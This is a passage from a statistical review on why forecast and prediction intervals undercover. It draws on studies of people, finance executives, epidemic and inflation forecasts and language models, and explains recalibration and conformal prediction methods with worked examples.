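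Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. An easy way to achieve it is to issue 99.5% intervals. Only 0.5% of patients would then have outcomes outside their intervals, and even if they all belonged to the same tenth of the population, that group's miss rate would be 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can achieve this guarantee with intervals that are narrower on average.

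With normal errors of constant spread, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. If the guarantee had to include groups as small as 1% of patients, the intervals would be 78% wider than 95% intervals. In this example, ordinary 95% intervals would already have the right coverage in every group, but the extra width is needed for a guarantee that holds without assuming this.

Useful guarantees are possible for a limited list of groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. Barber and colleagues describe a method that uses held-out errors to find the width each group needs, then gives each patient the largest width among their groups. It works well if the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of records, but if the collection is too complex, the method is no better than issuing 99.5% intervals to everyone. Coverage for individuals can also approach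 95% as records accumulate, if we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes.

The difficulty extends beyond intervals for single outcomes. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome of patients with given characteristics.

In *PICPIs*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose grouping cases by their predictions instead of their characteristics. They look for ranges of predictions that contain the average outcome of the cases in them. For example, the range from 30% to 40% qualifies if it rains on 36% of the days with a forecast in that range. If the predictions are accurate enough, the width of the ranges shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of cases, so halving the width takes about eight times as many cases. The guarantee is about the average outcome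 in each range, so it is weaker than coverage for each case, but it applies to the number the user sees.

### Calibration in the tails

Coverage of central intervals also does not measure the size of a miss. A river that rises 1 centimetre above a 90% interval counts the same as one that rises 5 metres above it.

Suppose a forecast of the river level is correct up to its 95% quantile. Above that level, both the forecast and the true excesses are exponentially distributed, but the forecast mean is 1 metre and the true mean is 2 metres. The 90% central interval and all narrower central intervals have perfect coverage. Even a PIT histogram with 20 bins is flat, because its last bin contains all outcomes above the 95% quantile. Yet the river exceeds that quantile by more than 3 metres 1.1% of the time, compared with a forecast probability of 0.25%.

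Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, divide the problem into occurrence and severity. For a high threshold t, occurrence is correct if outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts imply. To check severity, they take the outcomes above t and calculate PIT values from the forecast distribution of the excess,

F_t(x) = [F(t + x) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

If severity is correct, these values are uniform. In the river example, with t at the 95% quantile, 32% of them, instead of 10%, would be above 0.9. Tail calibration requires both occurrence and severity to be correct in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome.

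Checking only how often outcomes exceed a threshold isn't enough, because it doesn't show how far they exceed it. Allen and colleagues describe outcomes drawn from an exponential distribution whose mean varies between occasions. The forecaster also uses an exponential distribution, but draws its mean independently from the same range of possibilities. On average, the forecasts give the right probability of exceeding any threshold. However, very large outcomes happen mainly when the true mean is large, and the forecaster doesn't know when that is, so outcomes exceed high thresholds by far more than the forecasts suggest.

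Proper scores don't solve the problem either. Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail, and extend it to sets of several scores. A strictly proper score does give the wrong distribution a worse expected value, but the difference can be arbitrarily small if the tails differ only far enough out. Tail checks are also limited by sample size, since only about ten of 200 outcomes will exceed a 95% quantile, which is too few to assess severity well.

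### Fourteen time series foundation models

Errors can also cancel between forecast horizons, or between high and low predictions. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measured both kinds of cancellation across 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, using the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. Each configuration is a dataset at one sampling frequency, from a field such as energy, traffic, weather or sales.

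Let r_h(τ) be the share of outcomes at or below the τ quantile at horizon h, minus τ. Let c_h(τ) be the same share, without subtracting τ, among forecasts that gave a similar value for that quantile. With H horizons, the errors at one level are:

- Pooled error: |(1/H) Σ_h r_h(τ)|.
- Horizon-wise error: (1/H) Σ_h |r_h(τ)|.
- Quantile-conditioned error: (1/H) Σ_h E|c_h(τ) − τ|.

The study averages each of them over the nine levels. The pooled error is the probabilistic calibration error with all horizons combined.

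Suppose a model forecasts traffic one day and seven days ahead, and half of its 90% quantiles are too low and half are too high. The table gives the share of outcomes at or below the quantile.

| Horizon | Low predictions | High predictions | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 99% | 87% | 93% |
| Seven days | 93% | 81% | 87% |

Overall coverage is 90%, so the pooled error is zero. Coverage is 3 percentage points too high at one horizon and 3 points too low at the other, so the horizon-wise error is 3 points. Coverage in the four groups is off by 9, 3, 3 and 9 points, so the quantile-conditioned error, their average, is 6 points.

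The errors always come in this order, apart from ties, because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values. Applying this across horizons gives

|(1/H) Σ_h r_h(τ)| ≤ (1/H) Σ_h |r_h(τ)|.

Within a horizon, r_h(τ) is the average of c_h(τ) − τ over all forecasts, so |r_h(τ)| ≤ E|c_h(τ) − τ|. Averaging this inequality over horizons and levels completes the proof.

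| Model | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Moirai-Small | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.128 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 0.104 | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Across all 14 models, the horizon-wise error was 40% higher than the pooled error on average. Adler and colleagues judged such models more favourably, but they had pooled all horizons. The difference between the two errors grew with forecast length, from 0.017 for short tasks to 0.047 for long ones on 21 configurations with tasks of several lengths.

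Some of these differences are due to chance, since coverage in a small group rarely matches the target exactly. The study estimated the chance component of the quantile-conditioned error by randomly swapping the records of hits and misses between series. For Moirai-Small, chance accounted for nearly half of the gap between the horizon-wise and quantile-conditioned errors. Among model-dataset pairs with at least 50 forecast windows, this gap was still statistically significant in 69%, and the gap between pooled and horizon-wise errors was significant in 86%.

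Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Its fault was mostly the same everywhere, and even a pooled check reveals it. Moirai-Small's faults were easier to overlook. On hourly air pollution data, its pooled error was 0.015, but 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile when it predicted pollution peaks, and only about 2% did when it predicted very low pollution. Chronos-T5-Small had a similar fault on Seattle traffic data, where 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile when it predicted congestion. Both models' predictions were too extreme, so the peaks tended to be lower than forecast and the congestion milder.

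The most striking cancellation was in Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. Coverage varied with the time of day and was wrong by up to 38 percentage points at some hours, but these errors offset each other, so the pooled error was only 0.008. Someone planning a journey for a particular hour would be relying on intervals with that hour's full coverage error.

Even a perfect forecast can appear miscalibrated if the same outcome occurs very often. Solar power at night is always zero, so every quantile of a perfect forecast is zero, and every outcome is at or below the quantile, whatever the quantile's level. This doesn't explain the main results, because leaving out datasets where one value made up more than 5% of outcomes reduced the average gap between horizon-wise and quantile-conditioned error only from 0.035 to 0.033.

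### Why one correction cannot fix every forecast

The study also tested recalibration methods that use past coverage to relabel a model's quantiles and apply the same correction to every forecast. For instance, if 84% of past outcomes were below the 90% quantile, these methods relabel it as the 84% quantile.

In the traffic example, a single correction can't help both horizons. A higher quantile would raise the seven-day share from 87% towards 90%, but it would also push the one-day share further above 90%. A lower quantile would do the opposite. Either way, one horizon is still wrong by at least 3 points, so the horizon-wise error is at least 1.5 points. The study proves in general that no such correction can reduce the horizon-wise error below half the original gap between that error and the pooled error. The same difficulty applies to high and low predictions, because the correction moves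 both in the same direction.

The experiments used 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. The researchers generally fitted each correction to the earliest 20% of windows and tested it on the rest. Isotonic recalibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve to past coverage, reduced the pooled error by 37%, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The gap between pooled and horizon-wise error grew by 24%, because the correction removed errors that all horizons shared but left those that cancelled out when horizons were pooled.

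Recalibration worked best for models with the same fault across datasets. It removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error for Sundial, Chronos-T5 and TimesFM, compared with 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. It could also help a lot on a single dataset. Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic contained only 77% of outcomes, and recalibration raised this to 91% by using the model's 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles as the endpoints.

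But the correction barely changed Moirai-Small's errors at pollution peaks, and it raised the horizon-wise error of the model's hourly traffic forecasts from 0.105 to 0.117. Across all models and datasets, it reduced the horizon-wise error in only 62% of cases, partly because past errors are an imperfect predictor of later ones. When the researchers fitted the corrections to randomly chosen windows instead of the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67%, but forecasters can't do this because it requires future data.

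Corrections fitted to the middle of the distribution may also fail in the tails. In another test with four models, the average error at the 1% quantile was 0.077 before recalibration. It rose to 0.103 when the researchers fitted the isotonic correction only to the quantiles from 10% to 90%, because the method then treated the 1% quantile like the 10% quantile. Platt scaling, which extends a smooth curve beyond the fitted levels, reduced the error to 0.039. Fitting the isotonic correction to the tail quantiles as well reduced the error to 0.019.

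## Where have narrow intervals hidden undercoverage?

Undercoverage is common in people's judgments, in institutional forecasts and in the output of AI systems.

### Early experiments on people

Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, studied how well untrained people can give probability distributions for quantities they don't know. They first reported their results in 1969. Participants gave a 50% interval for each quantity.

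A statistics blog post, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), quotes a result in which twice as many true values fell outside the intervals as inside, so coverage was about 33%.

If the errors were normally distributed and the intervals correctly centred, intervals with this coverage would be 64% as wide as they should be, and making them 57% wider would have fixed them. But Alpert and Raiffa thought it wasn't enough to tell people to widen their intervals, because the results varied so much across questions and individuals.

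### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Between June 2001 and March 2011, Duke University ran 40 quarterly surveys asking US finance executives to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The executives gave their expected return, a low return with a 1-in-10 chance of a worse result, and a high return with a 1-in-10 chance of a better one. The low and high figures form an 80% interval.

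Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed 13,346 of these forecasts. Only 36.3% of the intervals contained the actual return.

The executives' intervals averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave intervals wider than that. An individual interval could still look sensible, because a typical one might have run from −2% to 12.5%, which allows for both a loss and a healthy gain.

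The intervals' narrow width can account for nearly all of the undercoverage. Intervals 34% as wide as they should be would cover about 34% of outcomes if returns were normal and the intervals correctly centred. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, also found no systematic bias in the expected returns in 14,800 forecasts over 12 years, so biased centres are an unlikely explanation.

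The survey period included the 2008 financial crisis, so a change in the market could partly explain the low coverage. Executives lowered the bottom of their intervals when the market was uncertain, but not by enough, and coverage was worst at those times. Even in the least volatile quarters, though, the intervals covered only 59% of returns, so the crisis can't be the whole explanation.

The coverage figure is less precise than it would be with 13,346 independent forecasts. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and the one-year periods in successive surveys overlapped by nine months. The surveys therefore cover only about ten separate years of returns. The comparison of widths is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the market moved after each survey.

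Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted responded, so the respondents may not have been typical. But Ben-David and colleagues cite a study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki that found similar miscalibration among Japanese chief executives in 50 years of survey data.

Executives who gave narrow intervals for the stock market also gave narrow intervals for their own firms' projects. Their firms tended to invest more and carry more debt, although Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overconfidence was the cause. Boutros and colleagues found that executives widened their intervals after a miss but remained miscalibrated.

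### Epidemics and inflation

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from its teams' different models into an ensemble. In *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) evaluated 24 teams' forecasts of weekly cases. Most of the models beat a simple baseline, and ensembles did best overall.

These averages hid a serious failure. When Lopez and colleagues separated periods of rising and falling cases, they found that coverage of 95% intervals dropped below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most need reliable forecasts.

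The most natural explanation is that the process changed, since a new variant can quickly make recent trends a poor guide. But there were only a few waves caused by new variants, and many states experienced them at about the same time, so even a very large number of forecasts gives limited evidence about how intervals would perform in the next wave.

The Bank of England publishes its inflation and GDP growth forecasts as fan charts, which show ranges of probabilities as shaded bands. The bands widen further into the future, which makes the charts look appropriately cautious. Pohle found that the inflation forecasts contained much more information than the growth forecasts and clearly outperformed relevant benchmarks. At most quantiles, though, the information decreased at longer horizons, and miscalibration often increased once none was left.

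As with growth, the upper quantiles of the inflation forecasts were worse than the lower ones. This makes the tops of the bands less reliable, but it doesn't show that they were too low, because the miscalibration term has no sign.

### Language models forecasting the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 large language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The questions came from news articles and were resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The models' training data ended before September 2025, but they could search about 320,000 articles published from January to August.

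| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

No model reached 90%. If the questions were independent, even the best model's shortfall would be more than 11 standard errors.

Some of the questions hardly required forecasting. One asked how much annual climate finance developed nations had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure governments settled in 2024. Such questions should make high coverage easier to achieve. But an automated system produced the questions and answers, and any wrong answers would lower coverage for every model.

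Language models can make a narrow range look well considered. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, it answered 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It gave no probability for the range, so nobody could check its calibration. Murphy and Winkler raised the same objection to temperature ranges in the 1970s.

Ranges without a stated probability tend to be too narrow to serve as 90% intervals. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 68.2% of outcomes when the prompt didn't specify a level and 75.3% when it specified 90%. For Claude Opus 4.6, coverage was 67.0% and 73.6%, respectively.

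Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were relatively wide but still missed 32% of outcomes, which suggests that many were far from the right place. Qin and Andriushchenko compared the models with an interval score calculated on logarithms, so that questions with answers in the millions did not dominate those with single-digit answers. Missing the outcome by a factor of two adds a penalty of 20 × log 2, or 13.9, to this score. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage.

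Average coverage also hid a difference between easy and hard questions. Coverage was about 86% when a model answered after one round of searching and 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched longer when questions were harder. The models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, but they didn't widen them enough. A long search could serve as a warning, since users can see its length before the outcome is known.

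Coverage was also lower for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. This comparison needs more caution because it groups questions by their outcomes. Even a calibrated forecaster's intervals miss more often when outcomes are unexpectedly large, so some of the decline would still occur if large numbers were no harder to forecast.

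### Language models estimating facts

Language models' intervals also undercover when the models estimate existing quantities. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used 500 questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so the answer here is 13, for 10¹³.

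The study's 99% intervals covered only 65% of the answers on average, and asking for a higher confidence level barely changed the coverage. The models it used were small and are now old.

Epstein and colleagues proposed a "perception tunnel" to explain this. In their hypothesis, a language model works with only a slice of its full distribution for the answer. The slice contains a share β of the probability, and its position varies at random. An interval at level 1 − α then runs between the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the slice, so the probability it contains is

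β(1 − α/2) − βα/2 = β(1 − α).

If outcomes follow the full distribution, coverage can never exceed β. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's coverage with the prediction for β = 0.65.

| Nominal level | Observed coverage | Tunnel prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

The prediction is roughly right, but a simpler explanation fits these figures at least as well. If the model gave the same interval at every requested level, its coverage would be a constant 62%. Asking for 50% intervals would help distinguish the two explanations, because coverage would be about 33% under the tunnel explanation.

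The newer models in QuantSightBench did adjust their intervals to the requested level, though not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the shortfall in coverage grew as the level rose. If the intervals were normal and too narrow by a constant factor, the shortfall would shrink instead. With intervals 30% too narrow, for example, it would fall from 17 percentage points at 80% to 12 at 95%. The growing shortfall suggests that the models gave too little probability to extreme outcomes, as the tunnel hypothesis predicts.

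Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found even lower coverage. They asked 11 models for 95% intervals on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. The intervals covered between 9% and 44% of the true values, depending on the model and how much it was set to reason. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals covered 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but had no significant effect on coverage overall.

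Biased centres contributed to the undercoverage. For percentages from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. An interval centred on 18% would have to extend more than 22 percentage points upwards to include 40.3%.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed too. One example was a request for a percentage and a "95% confidence interval", which could mean the sampling error of a survey. For a survey of 5,000 people in which 40% have a condition, that interval extends only 1.4 percentage points on each side. It doesn't account for the chance that the model's percentage is wrong. Hobor and colleagues didn't test whether different wording would help.

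Some models also failed to give valid answers to many questions, often because they declined to estimate or asked for clarification. If those questions were harder than average, coverage on the full set would have been even lower.

*OpenEstimate* (2025) tested six leading models on estimates of real-world quantities and found that their answers were about as informative as five observations from the underlying data. An interval based on so little information should be very wide. For example, if 40% of a population has a condition, the percentage in a random sample of five people has a standard error of 22 points.

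### AI estimates of causal effects

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested AI systems on questions about cause and effect, such as how irrigation affects soil erosion. The systems' intervals are estimates of effects, not forecasts, but they can be checked in the same way because Leban and colleagues simulated the data and so knew the true effects.

Twelve models received a written story and, for some tasks, a table of data to analyse with code. Only 39% of their 2,231 usable 95% intervals contained the true effect. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, but only 46% of its intervals contained the true effect. That pass rate could easily have made users trust its intervals too much.

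Measurement error made undercoverage much worse. In some tasks, the table contained several noisy measurements of an important variable instead of the variable itself. Coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the noisiest measurements.

Leban and colleagues classified 72% of the missed intervals as well centred but too narrow. The typical interval in this group needed to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true effect. In another 27% of misses, the estimate was too far from the true effect.

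However, the study's definition of "well centred" is generous for small effects. In one task, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate missed 86% of the effect, yet the study gives a relative error of about 0.09, within its limit of 0.25. That figure matches the error divided by one plus the size of the effect. On this scale, an estimate of zero would count as well centred for any effect up to one third. The 27% figure therefore probably understates how common biased estimates were.

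In 95% of the numerical failures of eight leading models, the analysis used a standard formula, resampled the data, or did both. These methods estimate how much the answer would vary with a new sample if the chosen statistical model were correct. They don't normally account for the possibility that another reasonable statistical model would give a very different answer, so the intervals were too short.

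Another task had this problem. The true effect was 0.42, but the data had almost no comparable treated and untreated cases, so the estimate depended on how the analyst filled that gap. Linear and quadratic adjustments gave 0.34 to 0.41, a more flexible curve gave 0.11, and another approach gave 0.20 or 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three attempts. An interval based on only one of these approaches does not reflect how much they disagree.

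The intervals came from repeated attempts by 12 models at no more than 73 tasks, so they are far from independent. But the overall shortfall is too large for this to change the conclusion, and coverage was below 95% for every model.

### AI weather ensembles as a counterexample

AI systems don't always produce overconfident forecasts. Weather ensembles, for example, may not be overconfident, which we can check by comparing each ensemble's spread with its error.

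Suppose the observed temperature and the K members of an ensemble are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². The expected squared error of the ensemble's mean is then

σ²(1 + 1/K).

In a 50-member ensemble, the typical error should be only 1% larger than the spread. If it is much larger, the ensemble is overconfident.

In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) found that GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, had a better CRPS than a leading physics-based ensemble on 97% of the targets tested. Its spread was generally close to its error and its rank histograms were fairly flat, so its good scores didn't depend on understating uncertainty.

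The study also tested an ensemble built from a deterministic AI model, which gives a single forecast for each set of starting conditions. The ensemble's forecasts came from varying those conditions slightly. This ensemble was overconfident. It allowed for uncertainty about the current weather but not for the model's own errors in predicting what would happen next.

Weather is an unusually favourable case because AI models can learn from decades of observations and forecasters can check new predictions every day. The spread also matches the error only on average.

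### How much too narrow were the intervals?

These studies used nominal levels from 50% to 99%, so their coverage figures are hard to compare directly. The table converts each figure to an implied width, which is the width of the intervals relative to correct ones, assuming normal errors and correctly centred intervals.

| Intervals | Nominal level | Coverage | Implied width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, unknown quantities | 50% | 33% | 64% |
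| US finance chiefs, share returns | 80% | 36% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, news questions | 90% | 79% | 76% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, news questions | 90% | 62% | 53% |
| Small language models, powers of ten | 99% | 65% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, population statistics | 95% | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, causal effects | 95% | 46% | 31% |

These figures are rough estimates, because biased centres and occasional very large errors also lower coverage. The intervals may have been wider than the table implies. The finance chiefs' intervals provide the best check on the method. They were actually 34% as wide as the historical range, close to the implied 37%.

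The table is also not a ranking of people against AI systems, because their tasks were so different. A finance chief can't know next year's return, but an AI system with enough clean data can estimate a causal effect quite precisely.

### Do people reward narrow intervals?

People may give narrow intervals partly because others find them more useful. In the 1990s, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster argued that people trade accuracy for informativeness when they give a range. If a host asks how many guests to expect, "between 5 and 500" is almost certain to be right but useless for planning dinner. "Between 20 and 25" is more helpful, even if the actual number falls just outside that range.

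This could explain some undercoverage in conversation, but it explains the finance chiefs' undercoverage less well. They were asked directly for 1-in-10 chances and didn't have to give their names, although about half did. They had little obvious reason to impress anyone with a narrow interval. Habits from meetings and presentations might still have affected their answers, but the survey can't distinguish such habits from a sincere belief that returns were more predictable than they were.

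Language models might have learned a similar preference for narrow ranges from human writing or from people's ratings of their answers. The QuantSightBench results partly test this. GPT-5.4's coverage was 22 percentage points below 90% when the prompt didn't state a level, and explicitly asking for 90% intervals raised it by 7 points. The preference could therefore account for about a third of the shortfall, but the other 15 points remained even when the prompt stated the required level.

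## How can undercoverage be repaired, and what does it cost in width?

If a forecaster's past intervals were too narrow, recalibration uses past errors to estimate how much wider the next ones should be. The right method depends on whether the forecaster issues a full predictive distribution or only a point forecast, and on whether the process being forecast is stable.

### Relabelling quantiles

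Suppose 154 of the last 200 outcomes, or 77%, fell inside a forecaster's 90% intervals. These are really 77% intervals, so the forecaster needs wider ones to issue under the 90% label. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, find them from past PIT values:

1. Calculate the PIT value of each past outcome.
2. For each level p, calculate R(p), the share of PIT values at or below p.
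3. Smooth R with isotonic regression.
4. Replace each new predictive distribution F(x) with R(F(x)).

The new 90% interval runs between the levels at which R(p) is 5% and 95%. With 200 outcomes, these are roughly the tenth PIT values from each end. If the errors are normal and only the spread is wrong, 77% coverage means the reported standard deviation is 73% of the true one. The new interval then runs from the forecaster's original 1.2% quantile to the 98.8% quantile, and is 37% wider than the old interval. A forecaster who supplies only the quantiles from 5% to 95% can't make this correction without guessing the shape of the tails.

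Relabelling preserves the information in the forecasts as long as R is strictly increasing, because anyone who knows R can then recover the original forecast. If the forecaster gave wider intervals on changeable days than on settled ones, the new intervals will also be wider on changeable days.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples, measuring calibration error by the squared gaps between nominal and empirical levels. For a neural network, the error fell on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For a linear model, it fell on six but rose on the other two, from 0.053 to 0.057 and from 0.073 to 0.083. The method's guarantee requires enough independent past cases from the same process.

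*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) adds a second test, that recalibration should barely raise the model's loss. Otherwise, a method could achieve calibration by replacing every forecast with the long-run distribution.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction needs only point forecasts. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the steps:

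1. Hold out some past cases and train the model on the rest.
2. Calculate the model's absolute error on each held-out case.
3. Sort the n errors and take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. Extend the interval by this amount on each side of every new forecast.

With 99 held-out errors and a 90% target, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If the 90th smallest error is 5°F and the model predicts a high of 73°F, the interval runs from 68 to 78°F.

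If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the interval contains the new outcome. The new error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when it ranks among the 90 smallest of all 100. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, so the probability is 90/100. Without ties, coverage also can't exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the intervals aren't much wider than the guarantee requires.

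This argument doesn't require normal errors or an accurate model. An inaccurate model has large held-out errors, so its intervals are wide.

The 90% is an average over all the held-out sets that could have occurred. Coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 independent errors and about 1 point for sets of 999. With fewer than nine errors, k is larger than n, and only an infinite interval meets the guarantee. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

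### Letting the width vary

Split conformal prediction in this form gives every case an interval of the same width, which is too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. Schweizer and colleagues describe such intervals as valid but often conservative.

Romano and colleagues therefore start from a model that predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles for each case, then use held-out cases to correct them. Each held-out outcome's score is its distance to the nearer end of its predicted interval, made negative if the outcome fell inside. For an interval from 68 to 78°F, an outcome of 80°F scores 2 and an outcome of 75°F scores −3. With 99 held-out scores, the forecaster takes the 90th smallest and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. If that score is 1.5, an interval from 68 to 78°F becomes 66.5 to 79.5°F. If it is negative, the intervals narrow.

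The scores are exchangeable whenever the cases are, so the same ranking argument guarantees 90% coverage. A variant corrects each end of the interval separately, which also controls how often outcomes fall above the interval and how often they fall below it.

In a simulation with outliers and a spread that varied between cases, the constant-width intervals covered 91.4% of outcomes with an average width of 2.91. The quantile version covered 91.1% with an average width of 1.99, or 32% narrower. Romano and colleagues also found that the quantile version gave shorter intervals than competing methods across 11 real datasets. Sesia and Candès (2019) proved in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that the method is efficient in large samples under additional assumptions.

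However, correcting interval widths case by case doesn't always make the intervals narrower on average. In *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026) trained machine-learning models to reproduce six rates from a weather simulation, such as how fast cloud droplets merge into raindrops. They built 90% intervals with both methods.

| | Constant-width method | Quantile method |
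|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, all models and rates | 87.6% to 92.0% | 86.4% to 90.6% |
| Coverage of small droplet-merging rates | Almost 100% | About 90% |
| Coverage of large droplet-merging rates | Far below 90% | About 90% |
| Average width | Narrowest for all six rates | Up to about 1,000 times as wide for rain freezing |

The constant-width method does better on average coverage and width, but it achieves its narrow width by missing many of the large rates. Grouping cases by their outcomes can exaggerate this shortfall, as with the language models' news forecasts. However, the quantile method covered about 90% in the same size groups, so the grouping can't explain the whole shortfall. Simm and colleagues prefer the quantile method when large values matter most.

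### The price of coverage

The extra width needed to repair undercoverage depends on the size of the shortfall and on the tails of the error distribution. In the table, the 90% intervals are correctly centred, and each is too narrow by the same factor. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Coverage before the repair | Extra width, normal errors | Extra width, heavy-tailed errors |
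|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14% | 22% |
| 77% | 37% | 57% |
| 60% | 95% | 141% |

If the forecasts are biased, widening the intervals without correcting the bias makes them much wider than necessary. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the forecasts are always too high by 1. Symmetric intervals around these forecasts must be 39% wider to reach 90% coverage than if the forecaster first removed the bias.

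Published studies tend to overstate effects because journals favour positive results. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* corrected for this by giving more weight to studies with unfavourable results. For ManyBabies 1, which had 104 results from infant laboratories, the correction raised the coverage of one model's 95% intervals from 88.5% to 95.2% and narrowed them by 19%.

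The same approach achieved much less on ManyBabies 4, which had 33 results. The models constructed intervals in two ways, one based on a smoothed distribution of past effects and the other on a standard formula. Some also used meta-regression, which adjusts forecasts for characteristics such as the infants' age.

| ManyBabies 4, 95% intervals | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed distribution, all four models | 84.8% to 87.9% | 2.62 to 2.68 |
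| Standard formula, two models without meta-regression | 84.8% and 87.9% | 2.79 and 2.83 |
| Standard formula, meta-regression | 100% | 6.30 |
| Standard formula, meta-regression with bias correction | 100% | 9.63 |

The widths are in standard deviations of the infants' responses, and the average effect in the earlier studies was 0.33. An interval 6.30 wide therefore includes effects many times larger than that average in either direction.

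Most of that width was unnecessary. If the errors were normal and the intervals well centred, raising coverage from 84.8% to 95% would require intervals about 37% wider, with a width of roughly 3.6. The study suggests that the widest intervals arose because the reweighting interacted with the formula and inflated the estimated uncertainty. The laboratories' results also varied for reasons that none of the models measured, so some extra width was unavoidable.

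### Adaptive conformal inference

If errors grow over time, a new error is more likely to rank near the top, and the guarantee for split conformal prediction no longer applies. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, respond by changing the level after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate and α_t the miss rate used to construct the interval at time t. Then

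α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. The interval extends to the 1 − α_t quantile of recent errors, so a miss makes the next interval wider and a hit makes it slightly narrower.

Suppose the target is 90%, γ is 0.05, and the temperature errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3°F. The first three outcomes are a miss, a hit and another miss.

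| Day | α_t | Level used | Distance on each side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | 4.9°F | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | 5.8°F | Hit |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | 5.6°F | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | 7.3°F | |

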